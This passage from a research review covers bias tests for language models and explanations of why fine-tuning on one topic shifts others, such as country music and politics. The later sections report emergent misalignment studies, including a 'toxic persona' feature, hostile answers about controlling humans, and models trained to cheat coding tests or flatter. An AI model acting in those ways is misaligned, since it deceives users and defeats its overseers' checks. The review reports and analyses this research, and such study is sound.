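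The researchers then tested words with no social content. "Restore" and "cause" are both neutral, but people usually restore good things, such as peace, and cause bad ones, such as damage. When asked to rate such words directly, the models gave the two groups similar ratings. In the association test, they still tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency.

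So reasoning doesn't remove all learned associations. Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings in values from the model's later training, which covers race and gender but not the reputation of verbs. If they are right, reasoning might also leave a link between country music and conservatism in place, since developers have little reason to train against it. They did not test such associations.

### RPAM

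Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities doesn't need to make it choose. The *Relative Probability Association Metric*, or RPAM, which Hodel and colleagues published in July 2026, measures how likely the model is to continue from one word to another. The researcher puts a target word into a neutral template, "These words are associated: [TARGET] and ...", and reads off the model's score z for each attribute word as the next word. A function called *softmax* turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

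p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) ÷ sum of exp(z(c, t)) over all attribute words c,

where t is the target and v the attribute word. This amounts to dividing the ordinary probability of each attribute word by the total for all the attribute words.

An invented example shows what the division does. The attribute words are "conservative" and "Republican" (set A) and "liberal" and "Democrat" (set B), and s is the average for A minus the average for B, as in the WEAT:

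| Target | Measure | conservative | Republican | liberal | Democrat | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fiddle | Raw, per million | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| fiddle | Normalised | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| saxophone | Raw, per million | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| saxophone | Normalised | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In raw probabilities, the saxophone's lean is only a tenth of the fiddle's, because this model rarely continues "saxophone" with a political word of any kind. Once normalised, the two leans are equally strong. The effect size d then follows the WEAT formula, with p in place of the cosine. Real tests use longer word lists, and Hodel and colleagues recommend at least eight words per set.

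The researchers ran the ten WEAT tests on Mistral-7B, its chat version Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the much smaller GPT-2. The tests measure associations such as those of flowers, insects and names with pleasantness, and of gender with careers. All ten associations appeared in all three models, in the same direction as in people. Earlier measures had missed some of them in GPT-2, and normalisation seems to explain the improvement. When the researchers used a slightly different template to score words for pleasantness in GPT-2, the scores' correlation with people's ratings was 0.85 with normalisation and 0.02 without it. RPAM scores also correlate with some of what the models write.

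The GPT-2 results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Hodel and colleagues chose their templates by trying variants on GPT-2 and comparing the results with human associations, including the WEAT ones. The Mistral models are a fairer test. All ten tests also concern associations that people are known to have. Negative controls, which pair concepts that nobody links, would show how often RPAM reports an association that isn't there.

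RPAM works only if the developer reveals the probabilities of all the attribute words, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4.

### The two-stage sorting test

In the word association test there is no correct label for "wedding". Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, went back to a design closer to the original IAT, in which every word has a correct place. The model gets one word at a time, "salary" for example, and two options:

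- In the congruent block, the options are "Male + Career" and "Female + Family".
- In the incongruent block, they are "Female + Career" and "Male + Family".

The correct option for "Salary" is whichever one contains "Career". A model that doesn't associate gender with work should sort words equally well in both blocks. *Interference* means that the model makes more mistakes in the incongruent block, much as people slow down when insects share a key with pleasant words.

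Refusals could distort this comparison. If a model declined to answer more often in one block, and the researchers counted each refusal as a mistake, the result would look like interference. Cohen and Kincaid therefore used two statistical models. The first estimates the probability that a model gives a usable answer, A or B. The second looks only at usable answers and estimates the probability that they are correct. Both allow for some words being harder than others. The measure of interference is

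ΔP = P(correct | congruent block) − P(correct | incongruent block).

They tested three models from 2025 on two topics, with 80 words per block:

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

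The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which very probably contain the true values. All three models gave usable answers more than 98% of the time, so refusals don't explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4's score on careers amounts to about seven extra mistakes in 80 words. When the researchers shuffled the block labels, which should remove any real effect, the estimate fell to about 0.004.

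GPT-5 may still link men with careers despite its null result. Deciding whether "salary" belongs under career or family is easy for a strong model, so it may sort correctly even if it has an association that a harder task would reveal. By default, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer and Claude Sonnet 4 does not, which may explain part of the difference in their results. The evidence is also thin because each model went through each topic only once. Cohen and Kincaid treat a null result as a lack of detectable interference, not as proof of neutrality.

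### Semantic leakage

Associations also appear in ordinary sentences. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this *semantic leakage*. They defined it as occurring when a word in the prompt unduly influences the output, making the two more closely related in meaning than one would expect in natural text.

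To measure it, they wrote 109 pairs of prompts. The control prompt might be "His favorite food is", and the test prompt adds an irrelevant concept: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". A separate program then scores how similar each completion is to the concept, "koalas". Each pair counts as

- 1 if the test completion is more similar to the concept than the control completion is,
- 0 if it is less similar,
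- 0.5 if there is no difference.

The *leak rate* is the average score over all pairs, as a percentage. If the control completion is "pizza" and the test completion is "eucalyptus leaves", the pair scores 1. A model unaffected by the mention of koalas would have a leak rate of about 50%, since the test completion would be more similar to "koala" than the control completion about half the time by chance.

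All 13 models in the study, from the GPT and Llama families, scored well above 50%. The exact figure depends on the program that judges similarity. GPT-4 scored 61% with one and 84% with another. The rate measures how often a concept leaks, not how strongly, so a faint trace counts as much as an obvious one. Llama models with extra training in following instructions leaked more than the versions without it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, the rate rose from 70% to 78% on one measure. Training a model to be more useful therefore doesn't necessarily weaken its associations, and may strengthen them.

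Gonen and colleagues suspect that many known gender biases are instances of semantic leakage. If a model continues "She works at the hospital as a" with "nurse", the word "she" has influenced the choice of job.

### Leakage to a different person

There is a more charitable reading of the school bus driver. The model may be building a profile of the man in the prompt, and a love of yellow is the only clue it has. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this reading by attaching the concept to somebody else. Their prompts came in versions such as these:

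- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

Henry's feelings about koalas are no evidence about Michael, yet all nine models leaked at rates above 50% when the names differed. Four of them leaked more with different names than with matching ones.

The researchers then applied the idea to gender, using 124 concepts with a stereotyped link to women or men. For example, a direct prompt described someone who shopped at a cosmetics store, and the indirect version described someone who only walked past it. The model had to give the person's likely gender. For concepts linked with women, the indirect prompts raised the share of "female" answers to 35%, from 14% for a control prompt with no such concept. Across all the concepts, the indirect prompts had 73% of the effect of the direct ones.

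Some of this might depend on how the models phrase their answers, so Chen and colleagues also looked at the next-token probabilities of four models without chat training. They used the shift in log-odds,

ΔLOR = log(P(female) ÷ P(male)) after the concept − log(P(female) ÷ P(male)) after the control,

where P(female) is the total probability of words such as "she". They reversed the sign for concepts linked with men, so that a positive number always means a shift toward the stereotype. The average was 0.81 for direct prompts and 0.66 for indirect ones, or 81% as much. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped gender. The controls weren't perfect, since even neutral places such as a coffee shop moved the models slightly toward "she" in the indirect prompts. This offset cancels out in the average over both kinds of concept.

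These results bear on premise 2 and its main alternative, the idea that training shifts the persona as a whole. The koala prompts give the model no information about Michael or the speaker from which to build a profile, but the concept still changes the answer. An association between two concepts can therefore affect a model's output without involving a persona.

The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning works the same way, because the researchers put the concept in the prompt and didn't change the model's weights. The model may also have inferred that the koalas mattered to the next sentence, whoever it was about. That would be a reasonable inference for a model trained to predict text, since writers seldom mention koalas for no reason and any stray detail looks deliberate in a prompt of only a sentence or two.

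### Open-ended discovery

All the tests so far start from an association the researcher already has in mind. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs a wider search. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages and looked for patterns in the characters.

Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a religion, a job or a political orientation, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model filled in the rest. With 79 attribute values and 36 situations, this came to 2,844 stories per model and language. Three other language models then read each story and recorded the character's remaining attributes. For each pair of attributes a and b, the researchers calculated the *lift*:

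lift(a, b) = P(b | a) ÷ P(b).

If 20% of all characters live in the countryside but 70% of the farm workers do, the lift is 70% divided by 20%, or 3.5. Pairs of traits were kept if they had a lift of at least 2 and passed a test of statistical significance.

The search found 1,580 associations. Many are unremarkable, such as older characters being retired. To identify the harmful ones, the researchers asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. By this standard, every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, including models that score almost perfectly on standard bias tests. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. Larger and more capable models were no better. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but telling them to write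 diverse and inclusive characters did not.

The associations a model showed depended heavily on the language of the prompt. About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages the researchers connect with developing countries. An auditor who tests a model only in English will therefore miss many of its associations.

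A weakness of the method, which also affects work on fine-tuning, is that one attribute may stand in for another. Le Jeune and colleagues trace some of the harmful associations with Christian characters in English stories to a stereotype about working-class immigrants from Latin America. Counting pairs can't separate the two. The search is also limited to the 79 attribute values on the researchers' list.

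Results from free text also depend on whether the prompt asks the model to answer as a member of a group or to describe the group. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the researchers told GPT-4o mini that it was a Republican or a Democrat and had it interpret abstract images. A classifier correctly identified the assigned party from the answers 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. When GPT-4o mini instead predicted how Republicans and Democrats would interpret the images, the classifier was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 65% for predictions made by people. A test that only assigns the model a political identity could therefore miss a strong political association.

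Premise 1 holds up well for text-generating models where gender, race, religion and occupation are concerned. Politics has had less attention. The StereoTales models linked conservative characters with retirement in all ten languages, but none of these tests pairs political views with taste in music. The choice of test also matters, because each one uses a different part of the model's output:

| Test | What it scores | What the tester needs | Score if there is no association |
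|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Distances between word vectors | The vectors | 0 |
| RPAM | Token probabilities | Probabilities for every attribute word | 0 |
| Prompted word association test | Forced choices with no right answer | Ordinary chat access | 0 |
| Two-stage sorting test | Forced choices with a right answer | Ordinary chat access | 0 |
| Leak rate | Free text, usually a few words | Ordinary access and a program that scores similarity | 50% |
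| Story generation | Free text, about 200 words per story | Ordinary access and other models to read the stories | A lift of 1 |

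## Four explanations of how training on one topic changes another

Association tests measure a model's associations at one point in time, but Premise 2 is that training a model on one side of an association also changes the other. Researchers' proposed explanations of how this could happen fall into four groups.

- *Shared features.* Two topics depend on some of the same weights, so a change to one answer also changes the other.
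- *An inferred speaker.* The training answers are typical of a certain kind of person, and the model starts to answer other questions as that person would.
- *A general signal of badness.* The model represents the training answers as wrong or norm-breaking, and training makes all such output more likely.
- *Loosening.* Training weakens earlier habits, such as refusing, staying neutral or keeping to one coherent view, and whatever those habits held back comes out.

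Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, where the effects are large and easy to score. This evidence applies to music and politics partly by analogy.

### Shared features

The simplest case is a *linear model*, which multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model scores how warmly to speak of country music and of strict border controls. Each question reaches it as three numbers, which say how far the question involves rural life, music and immigration (all figures are invented):

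| | Rural life | Music | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country music | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Border controls | 0.55 | 0 | 0.84 |

Both rows are vectors with a length of about 1, and their cosine is 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.3. One training step on the music question changes the weights w by

Δw = η × g × u,

where u is the music vector, g is the gap between the desired score and the current one, and η is the *learning rate*, a small number that sets the size of the step. The score for any other question v then changes by

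Δf(v) = η × g × (u · v).

With η = 0.1 and g = 1, the music score rises by 0.10 and the border score by 0.03, although no training example mentioned borders. All of the border increase comes from the rural-life weight, which both questions use. With a cosine of 0, the border score would not have changed, and with a cosine of −0.3, it would have fallen by 0.03.

Weak overlaps with several training questions can add up to a large spillover. For example, four training questions might have gradients at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.3 to the border question's gradient. One step on each question raises its own score by 0.10 and the border score by 0.03. After all four steps, the untrained border question's score has risen by 0.12, more than that of any trained question.

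A language model is not linear in its input, but if the step is small enough, its output changes almost linearly with its weights. The *gradient* then takes the place of the input vector. This is a list with one entry per weight, showing how much a slight increase in that weight would change the answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples affect one another, derives the rule for a single step. If the model trains on example u, its log-probabilities for example o change by approximately

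Δ log p(o) ≈ −η × A × K × G.

G is the model's prediction for u minus the correct answer. K is the product of the two examples' gradients, and A adjusts for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. The thesis demonstrates the rule on handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, the model also gave "4" a higher probability for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but its prediction for a 0 barely changed.

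In this formula, G is close to zero when the model would already have given the training answer with near certainty, so training on that example changes very little anywhere. Unlike a cosine, the effect also isn't symmetric, because A and G differ between examples. Training on country music could change the model's answers about politics more than training on politics changes its answers about country music.

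### Why word vectors are the wrong place to look

The WEAT measures angles between word vectors, but K depends on gradients. "Banjo" and "Republican" can have similar vectors even if the weights that matter for recommending a song hardly matter for an opinion on taxes.

Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) wanted to sort training data into groups that don't interfere with one another. In *GradientSpace*, they found little correlation between how similar two examples are in meaning and how similar their gradients are. Examples with similar meanings can push the weights in opposite directions, and unrelated examples can reinforce each other.

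Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the gradients of Betley and colleagues' insecure-code examples with those of the security-class control, which contains the same code. Gradients often pointed the same way within a dataset but were often at right angles or opposed between datasets. Giordani subtracted the average gradient first, which tends to make two groups look more opposed than they are, and examined only one set of weights near the end of the model. Even so, identical answers produced distinguishable gradients, a difference that comparing the words in those answers could not have revealed.

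The formula covers one training step, but a fine-tuning run has hundreds. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested on 14 language tasks whether whole runs follow the linear picture. They often did when the models were asked to fill in a missing word, a task close to their pretraining. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) used the step-by-step decomposition to explain several known effects of fine-tuning on larger models. But as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, earlier work mostly assumed that the fine-tuned model stays close to the original and didn't measure how good the approximation was. The cosine example is probably a fair guide to a short run on a few hundred examples, but less reliable for a long run.

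### Overlap by meaning and overlap by accident

Features can share weights even when their meanings are unrelated, because a model represents many more features than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them. Packing features together in this way is called *superposition*, and it means that training on one feature can also change an unrelated one that overlaps with it.

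*Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry* (Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to emergent misalignment. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Minegishi's team measured how similar the training data were to a "harmful" direction inside the model and confirmed that the shared geometry pushes the model's output in that direction.

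Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on harmful data such as risky financial advice. The more the activity on a test prompt overlapped with the activity on the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two changed. The relationship disappeared when they replaced the training prompts with random directions. That comparison did not measure harmfulness, but the activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning also partly predicted how harmful the answer would be afterwards. These results are what one would expect from shared features, although they are only correlations, and Zhang and colleagues looked at one layer of the model at a time.

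Gradient overlap is compatible with the other explanations, because the formula holds for almost any small training step. A change of persona, for example, also has to reach the second topic through shared weights. The shared-features explanation adds that the overlap comes from particular concepts that both topics involve, such as rural life. In Chen and colleagues' koala prompts, Henry's liking for koalas affected Michael's favourite food, which shows concepts influencing each other in this way within a prompt.

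### An inferred speaker

Pretraining text has millions of authors, and a model predicts the next sentence better if it can infer what kind of person wrote the last one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models learn in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, the assistant is roughly like a character in a story that the model is writing, and fine-tuning data are evidence about what that character is like.

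Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence. To compare two personas, one multiplies the starting odds by a factor r for each answer:

final odds = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × ... × rₙ,

where r is the probability of the answer from one persona divided by its probability from the other. Suppose the odds on a conservative country fan, compared with the usual assistant, start at 1 to 1,000, and each training answer is twice as likely to come from the fan:

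| Answers seen | Combined factor | Odds on the country fan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 5 | 32 | about 1 to 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about even |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 33 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1,000 to 1 |

An answer that the fan is twice as likely to give is weak evidence on its own, since many people who aren't conservative like fiddles, but twenty such answers leave little doubt about the speaker. If the fan were only 1.1 times as likely to give each answer, it would take about 145 answers to reach the same odds, which is still within the 50 to 200 examples that Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat used to shift GPT-4.1.

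The calculation assumes the answers are independent. Twenty paraphrases of one remark about Dolly Parton amount to about one piece of evidence, which improves the odds only to 1 in 500. Training doesn't apply Bayes' rule either. It adjusts weights in small steps to make the training answers more probable, but this should shift the model in the same direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that training amplifies a persona because this makes the training answers more probable, and that it also amplifies everything else associated with that persona.

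Association tests could miss this effect. An inferred speaker can produce it without any link between fiddles and immigration, as long as each answer is slightly linked to a type of person. Every pair of concepts could then score close to zero on a test even though the dataset as a whole pointed clearly to one kind of speaker.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a very large number of components, few of which are active at once. People can often label a component by reading the texts that activate it most. This one had 2.1 million components, and the researchers trained it on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text, on the theory that the relevant concepts form at that stage. They then narrowed down the list:

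1. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on their 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most.
2. They *steered* the original model with each component, which means adding the component's pattern to the model's activity while it writes. They kept the ones that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. They subtracted the same patterns from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away.

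The researchers limited how strongly they added or subtracted each component so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Ten components remained. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other components related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

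Steering is better evidence than correlation because researchers change the suspected cause and observe the result. In GPT-4o, it shows that amplifying this component is enough to produce hostile answers. Whether the component is a persona is less clear, since one that responds to villains' speeches might just encode toxicity. The written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini more strongly suggests a persona. After the researchers rewarded the model for insecure code or wrong advice, its reasoning sometimes referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona".

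None of the ten components represents a social group or a political side. This is weak evidence about cultural associations, because the search began with misaligned answers and kept only the components that affected them.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

If fine-tuning edits a persona, the reach of its effect should depend on which persona it edits. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has one *default persona*, the assistant that answers when given no special instructions, and many *local personas* that appear under particular instructions. The default persona influences all the local ones. Training in a context that brings out the default persona should therefore change the model's behaviour everywhere, while training in a context far from that persona should have a more local effect.

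A context here is a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation. Zhao and colleagues took 15 system prompts, four behaviours and two small models, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each of the 120 combinations. One of the behaviours was mentioning goblins, after a case at OpenAI in which creature metaphors rewarded under a nerdy persona had spread to other conversations. The others were flattery, cheating on coding tests and shortened reasoning. They defined the *narrowness* of the result as

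narrowness = B(training context) − average B over other contexts,

where B measures how strongly the behaviour appears. Before training, they also measured how far each context was from the default, using the cosine distance between the model's average internal activity in the two. Greater distance went with narrower spread. The average correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

They then moved a context closer to the default. Using 8,000 ordinary web texts, they trained the model to respond under a playful-mentor prompt as it would have with no system prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the model to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt, it cheated about as often in other contexts. Narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training. The effect was much smaller for goblins, where narrowness fell from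 61.9 to 51.3.

The theory explains how changes spread from one context to another, which isn't quite the same as spreading from one topic to another. But it does suggest that typical fine-tuning is risky, because a company that trains on plain questions and answers, with no system prompt or only "You are a helpful assistant", would be editing the default persona. Zhao and colleagues have used this idea to design a training penalty that protects the default persona.

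The correlation might also arise without a hierarchy of personas. Distance between two patterns of activity measures their overlap in general, so contexts that are far apart may share fewer features, and behaviour would then spread less between them. The persona account may also fit future models less well. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether assistants will remain persona-like as developers add more training after pretraining.

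### A general signal of badness

A model may represent "this is the wrong thing to do" as a single direction in its internal activity, because so much of what people write concerns right and wrong. Training it to produce one kind of wrong answer, such as insecure code, would push it along that direction and make others more likely, such as quack remedies or plans to enslave humanity. This explanation doesn't require the model to imitate a particular kind of speaker, or to connect these topics through anything except people's disapproval of them.

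Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They fine-tuned models on several narrowly harmful datasets and found that the models converged on the same linear representation of general misalignment, which they could use to control the misaligned behaviour. Giordani likewise found a direction that both insecure code and other harmful responses activated.

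The signal may be broader than harm. A model could represent crude, tactless or eccentric answers as violations of what an assistant is supposed to say, which might be why training on merely unpopular tastes can also produce hostile answers. Cultural associations would still play a part, because the culture holds those tastes in low regard. But the tastes would be associated with disrepute, so training on them would produce improper answers in general rather than a particular set of opinions.

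A single signal can't fully explain even emergent misalignment. If it could, different datasets would produce the same mixture of bad behaviours in different amounts, but Wang and colleagues found different mixtures. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with one of the satire components produced factual errors. A signal of badness also doesn't explain why training on slanted but defensible answers about economics should shift a model's views on other political topics.

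### Why a broad change can be easier to learn than a narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice in general or only about medicine. Both behaviors fit the training data, so it is strange that training so often produces the broad one. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

The narrow version does exist. Soligo and colleagues obtained it by adding a penalty based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. They then compared the two solutions and found three advantages for the broad one:

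- It achieves a lower loss, meaning that it makes the training answers more probable. This is what they mean by efficiency.
- It is more stable, in that small disturbances do less to spoil it.
- It has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that training is strengthening something the model already uses.

The narrow solution can be thought of as needing an extra condition. The model has to learn to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine, and nothing in the training data rewards it for learning the limit.

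Ordinary adjustments to training don't seem to help. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules, hoping that some runs would end in a narrower solution. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour on other topics for the same or lower training loss. They acknowledge that they may just have missed the narrow solution.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this spillover follows a regular pattern. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and measured how often the same trait appeared on others. They converted each rate to its position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. When they plotted the converted rate on the trained topic against the rate on an untrained one, the points for each pair of topics lay close to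 a straight line, and the line was roughly the same for all five models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual limits on how much the weights change mostly moved a model along this line, reducing spillover only when the model also learned less of the trained behaviour.

The slope did change with which layers of the model were trained. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Suppose the unsafe rate on medicine rises from 50% to 84%, and the rate on do-it-yourself questions starts at 20%. The do-it-yourself rate would rise to 42% with the steeper slope and to 32% with the shallower one. Flattery, however, spread almost completely to the other topics, whichever layers were trained.

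These results fit an inferred speaker and a signal of badness about equally well, since both are broad solutions. The results also all concern harmful advice, cheating or flattery. The answer could easily be different when the question is whether it is easier for a model to become a country fan in every respect than to acquire only a taste for country music. Plenty of text describes people who like country music and vote for the left, so the model has had some training in separating musical taste from politics.

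### Loosening

The remaining possibility is that the content of the dataset hardly matters. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, stay balanced on contested subjects and keep to one point of view. Any further training might partly undo this.

*Forgetting safety training.* Giordani compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the base model, the version trained as an assistant, and that assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The assistant gave a low probability to an answer in which the speaker wishes to kill dangerous humans, while the base and insecure-code models gave it higher probabilities that were very similar to each other. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant favoured continuations like "help", and the other two spread their probability over more words, including "control" and "erase". Giordani concludes that fine-tuning erodes alignment and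 lets the base model's behaviour return. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues made models unlearn their refusals in one domain, such as cybersecurity, and found that this can also cause emergent misalignment.

A good deal of evidence suggests that forgetting is not the main cause. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had no safety training to forget. In separate experiments on o3-mini, which used rewards instead of example answers, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning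 an insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Secure code teaches nothing about murder or fraud, so the model had probably kept its earlier lessons about them.

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether misaligned models return to base behaviour, by scoring base and misaligned models' answers to each question. The scores usually differed significantly, and their average correlation was about 0.3, so one model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the other's. The base model may therefore have some influence on which questions get misaligned answers, but misaligned models do not simply revert to base behaviour.

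*Losing coherence.* An incoherent model can appear to have new opinions simply because its answers are more scattered. Two findings fit this explanation. Costa and Vicente found that secure code caused most of the loss of stability in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues found incidentally that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless human-written data.

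*Voicing opinions.* A chat model asked about immigration will usually set out both sides. Training it on confident opinions about music may teach it to voice opinions on other topics too, including immigration. The side it takes may reflect a lean from earlier training. This explanation is the most troublesome for research on politics, because a researcher who trained a model only on country music would see a political shift and might credit it to country music, when strong opinions on an unrelated topic such as cheese would have had the same effect.

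### Predictions that separate the explanations

The simplest check is to train on opposite datasets. If answers in the voice of country fans and of jazz fans shift a model's politics in opposite directions, loosening can't be the whole cause, because both datasets are equally opinionated. The results may still be a mixture. If c is the shift after country and j is the shift after jazz, then

common part = (c + j) ÷ 2 and opposed part = (c − j) ÷ 2.

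Suppose training on country music moves a model 12 points to the right on some scale and training on jazz moves it 4 points to the left, so that c = 12 and j = −4. The common part is 4 points to the right, which appears with either dataset and may be due to loosening. The opposed part is 8 points, which depends on the music. This split assumes that the two datasets are equally strong and that their effects add together. A researcher with only the country dataset would have attributed all 12 points to country music.

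Training on opposite datasets doesn't distinguish shared features from an inferred speaker, since both explanations predict opposite shifts. One way to distinguish them is to vary whose voice the data is in. For example, an encyclopaedia article about country music contains the concept but isn't written in a fan's voice. Another way is to ask the fine-tuned model about other people. A change in persona should mainly affect what the model says in its own voice, while a change in the link between two concepts should also affect how it describes other people, such as characters in its stories.

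| Test | Shared features | Inferred speaker | General badness | Loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on country fans' answers, then separately on jazz fans' | Opposite political shifts | Opposite political shifts | No political shift from either | The same shift from both |
| Train on neutral facts about country music | Some political shift | Little or none | None | Little or none |
| Train on strong opinions with no cultural link | Little or none | Little or none | None, if the opinions are respectable | As large a shift as from country music |
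| Keep the answers but add an innocent reason for them to the request | Much of the shift remains | The shift disappears | The shift disappears if the answers become acceptable | Much of the shift remains |
| Ask about strangers who like country music | Their politics shift too | Mainly the model's own opinions shift | No political shift | Mainly the model's own opinions shift |
| Look at which topics changed | Those that share concepts with the data | Those on which such a speaker has typical views | Those where a harmful or improper answer is possible | Those on which the model used to be guarded |

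These are tendencies, because the explanations can all be partly true of the same model. Researchers have already run one of the tests on insecure code, and mentioning a security class removed the hostility. That result favours the explanations based on an inferred speaker or a signal of badness over the other two.

Two of the four explanations, shared features and an inferred speaker, depend on cultural associations. If the cause is shared features, one concept is linked to another, as the argument's second premise claims, and a test that pairs country music with conservatism at least measures the right kind of link. If the model infers a speaker, each answer is linked to a kind of person, and that person to other opinions. These links are also cultural, but a test would have to measure what the whole dataset suggests about its speaker. A general signal of badness involves culture only where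 people look down on something in the data. If the cause is loosening, the country music is incidental, and an auditor who studied its associations would miss the cause.

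## Training on politically coded tastes and opinions

Two studies from 2026 trained models on opposite sides of a cultural or political divide. Training on opposing sports teams shifted both models' politics in much the same way, as loosening predicts, while training on opposing economic views and musical tastes mostly shifted them in opposite directions.

### Sports teams

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on answers to a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 98 teams from coastal US states and the other on 99 from the American South. Each answer was only a team name, such as "Clemson football". Americans tend to associate the coasts with liberal politics and the South with conservative politics, so Terry expected the two models to diverge politically.

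The test consisted of nine political questions, fixed in advance, on subjects such as abortion, gun rights and the two main parties. The models answered each question with one digit from 0 to 9. Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which show both where a model's answers centre and how certain it is.

On eight of the nine questions, the original model put more than 95% of its probability on one digit. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers more widely, and on some questions the centre of those answers moved by several points. But their answers shifted in the same direction. Both models became more favourable to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. Both often gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US deportation agency, a 0 where the original gave it a 5, and occasionally gave gay marriage a 1 instead of a 9.

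Terry had no control dataset of politically neutral preferences. The original model usually denies having opinions, and every training example expresses one, so, as Terry notes, the models may simply have learned to voice opinions. Training a third model on 98 examples about favourite vegetables would have shown how much of the change came from learning to voice opinions in general.

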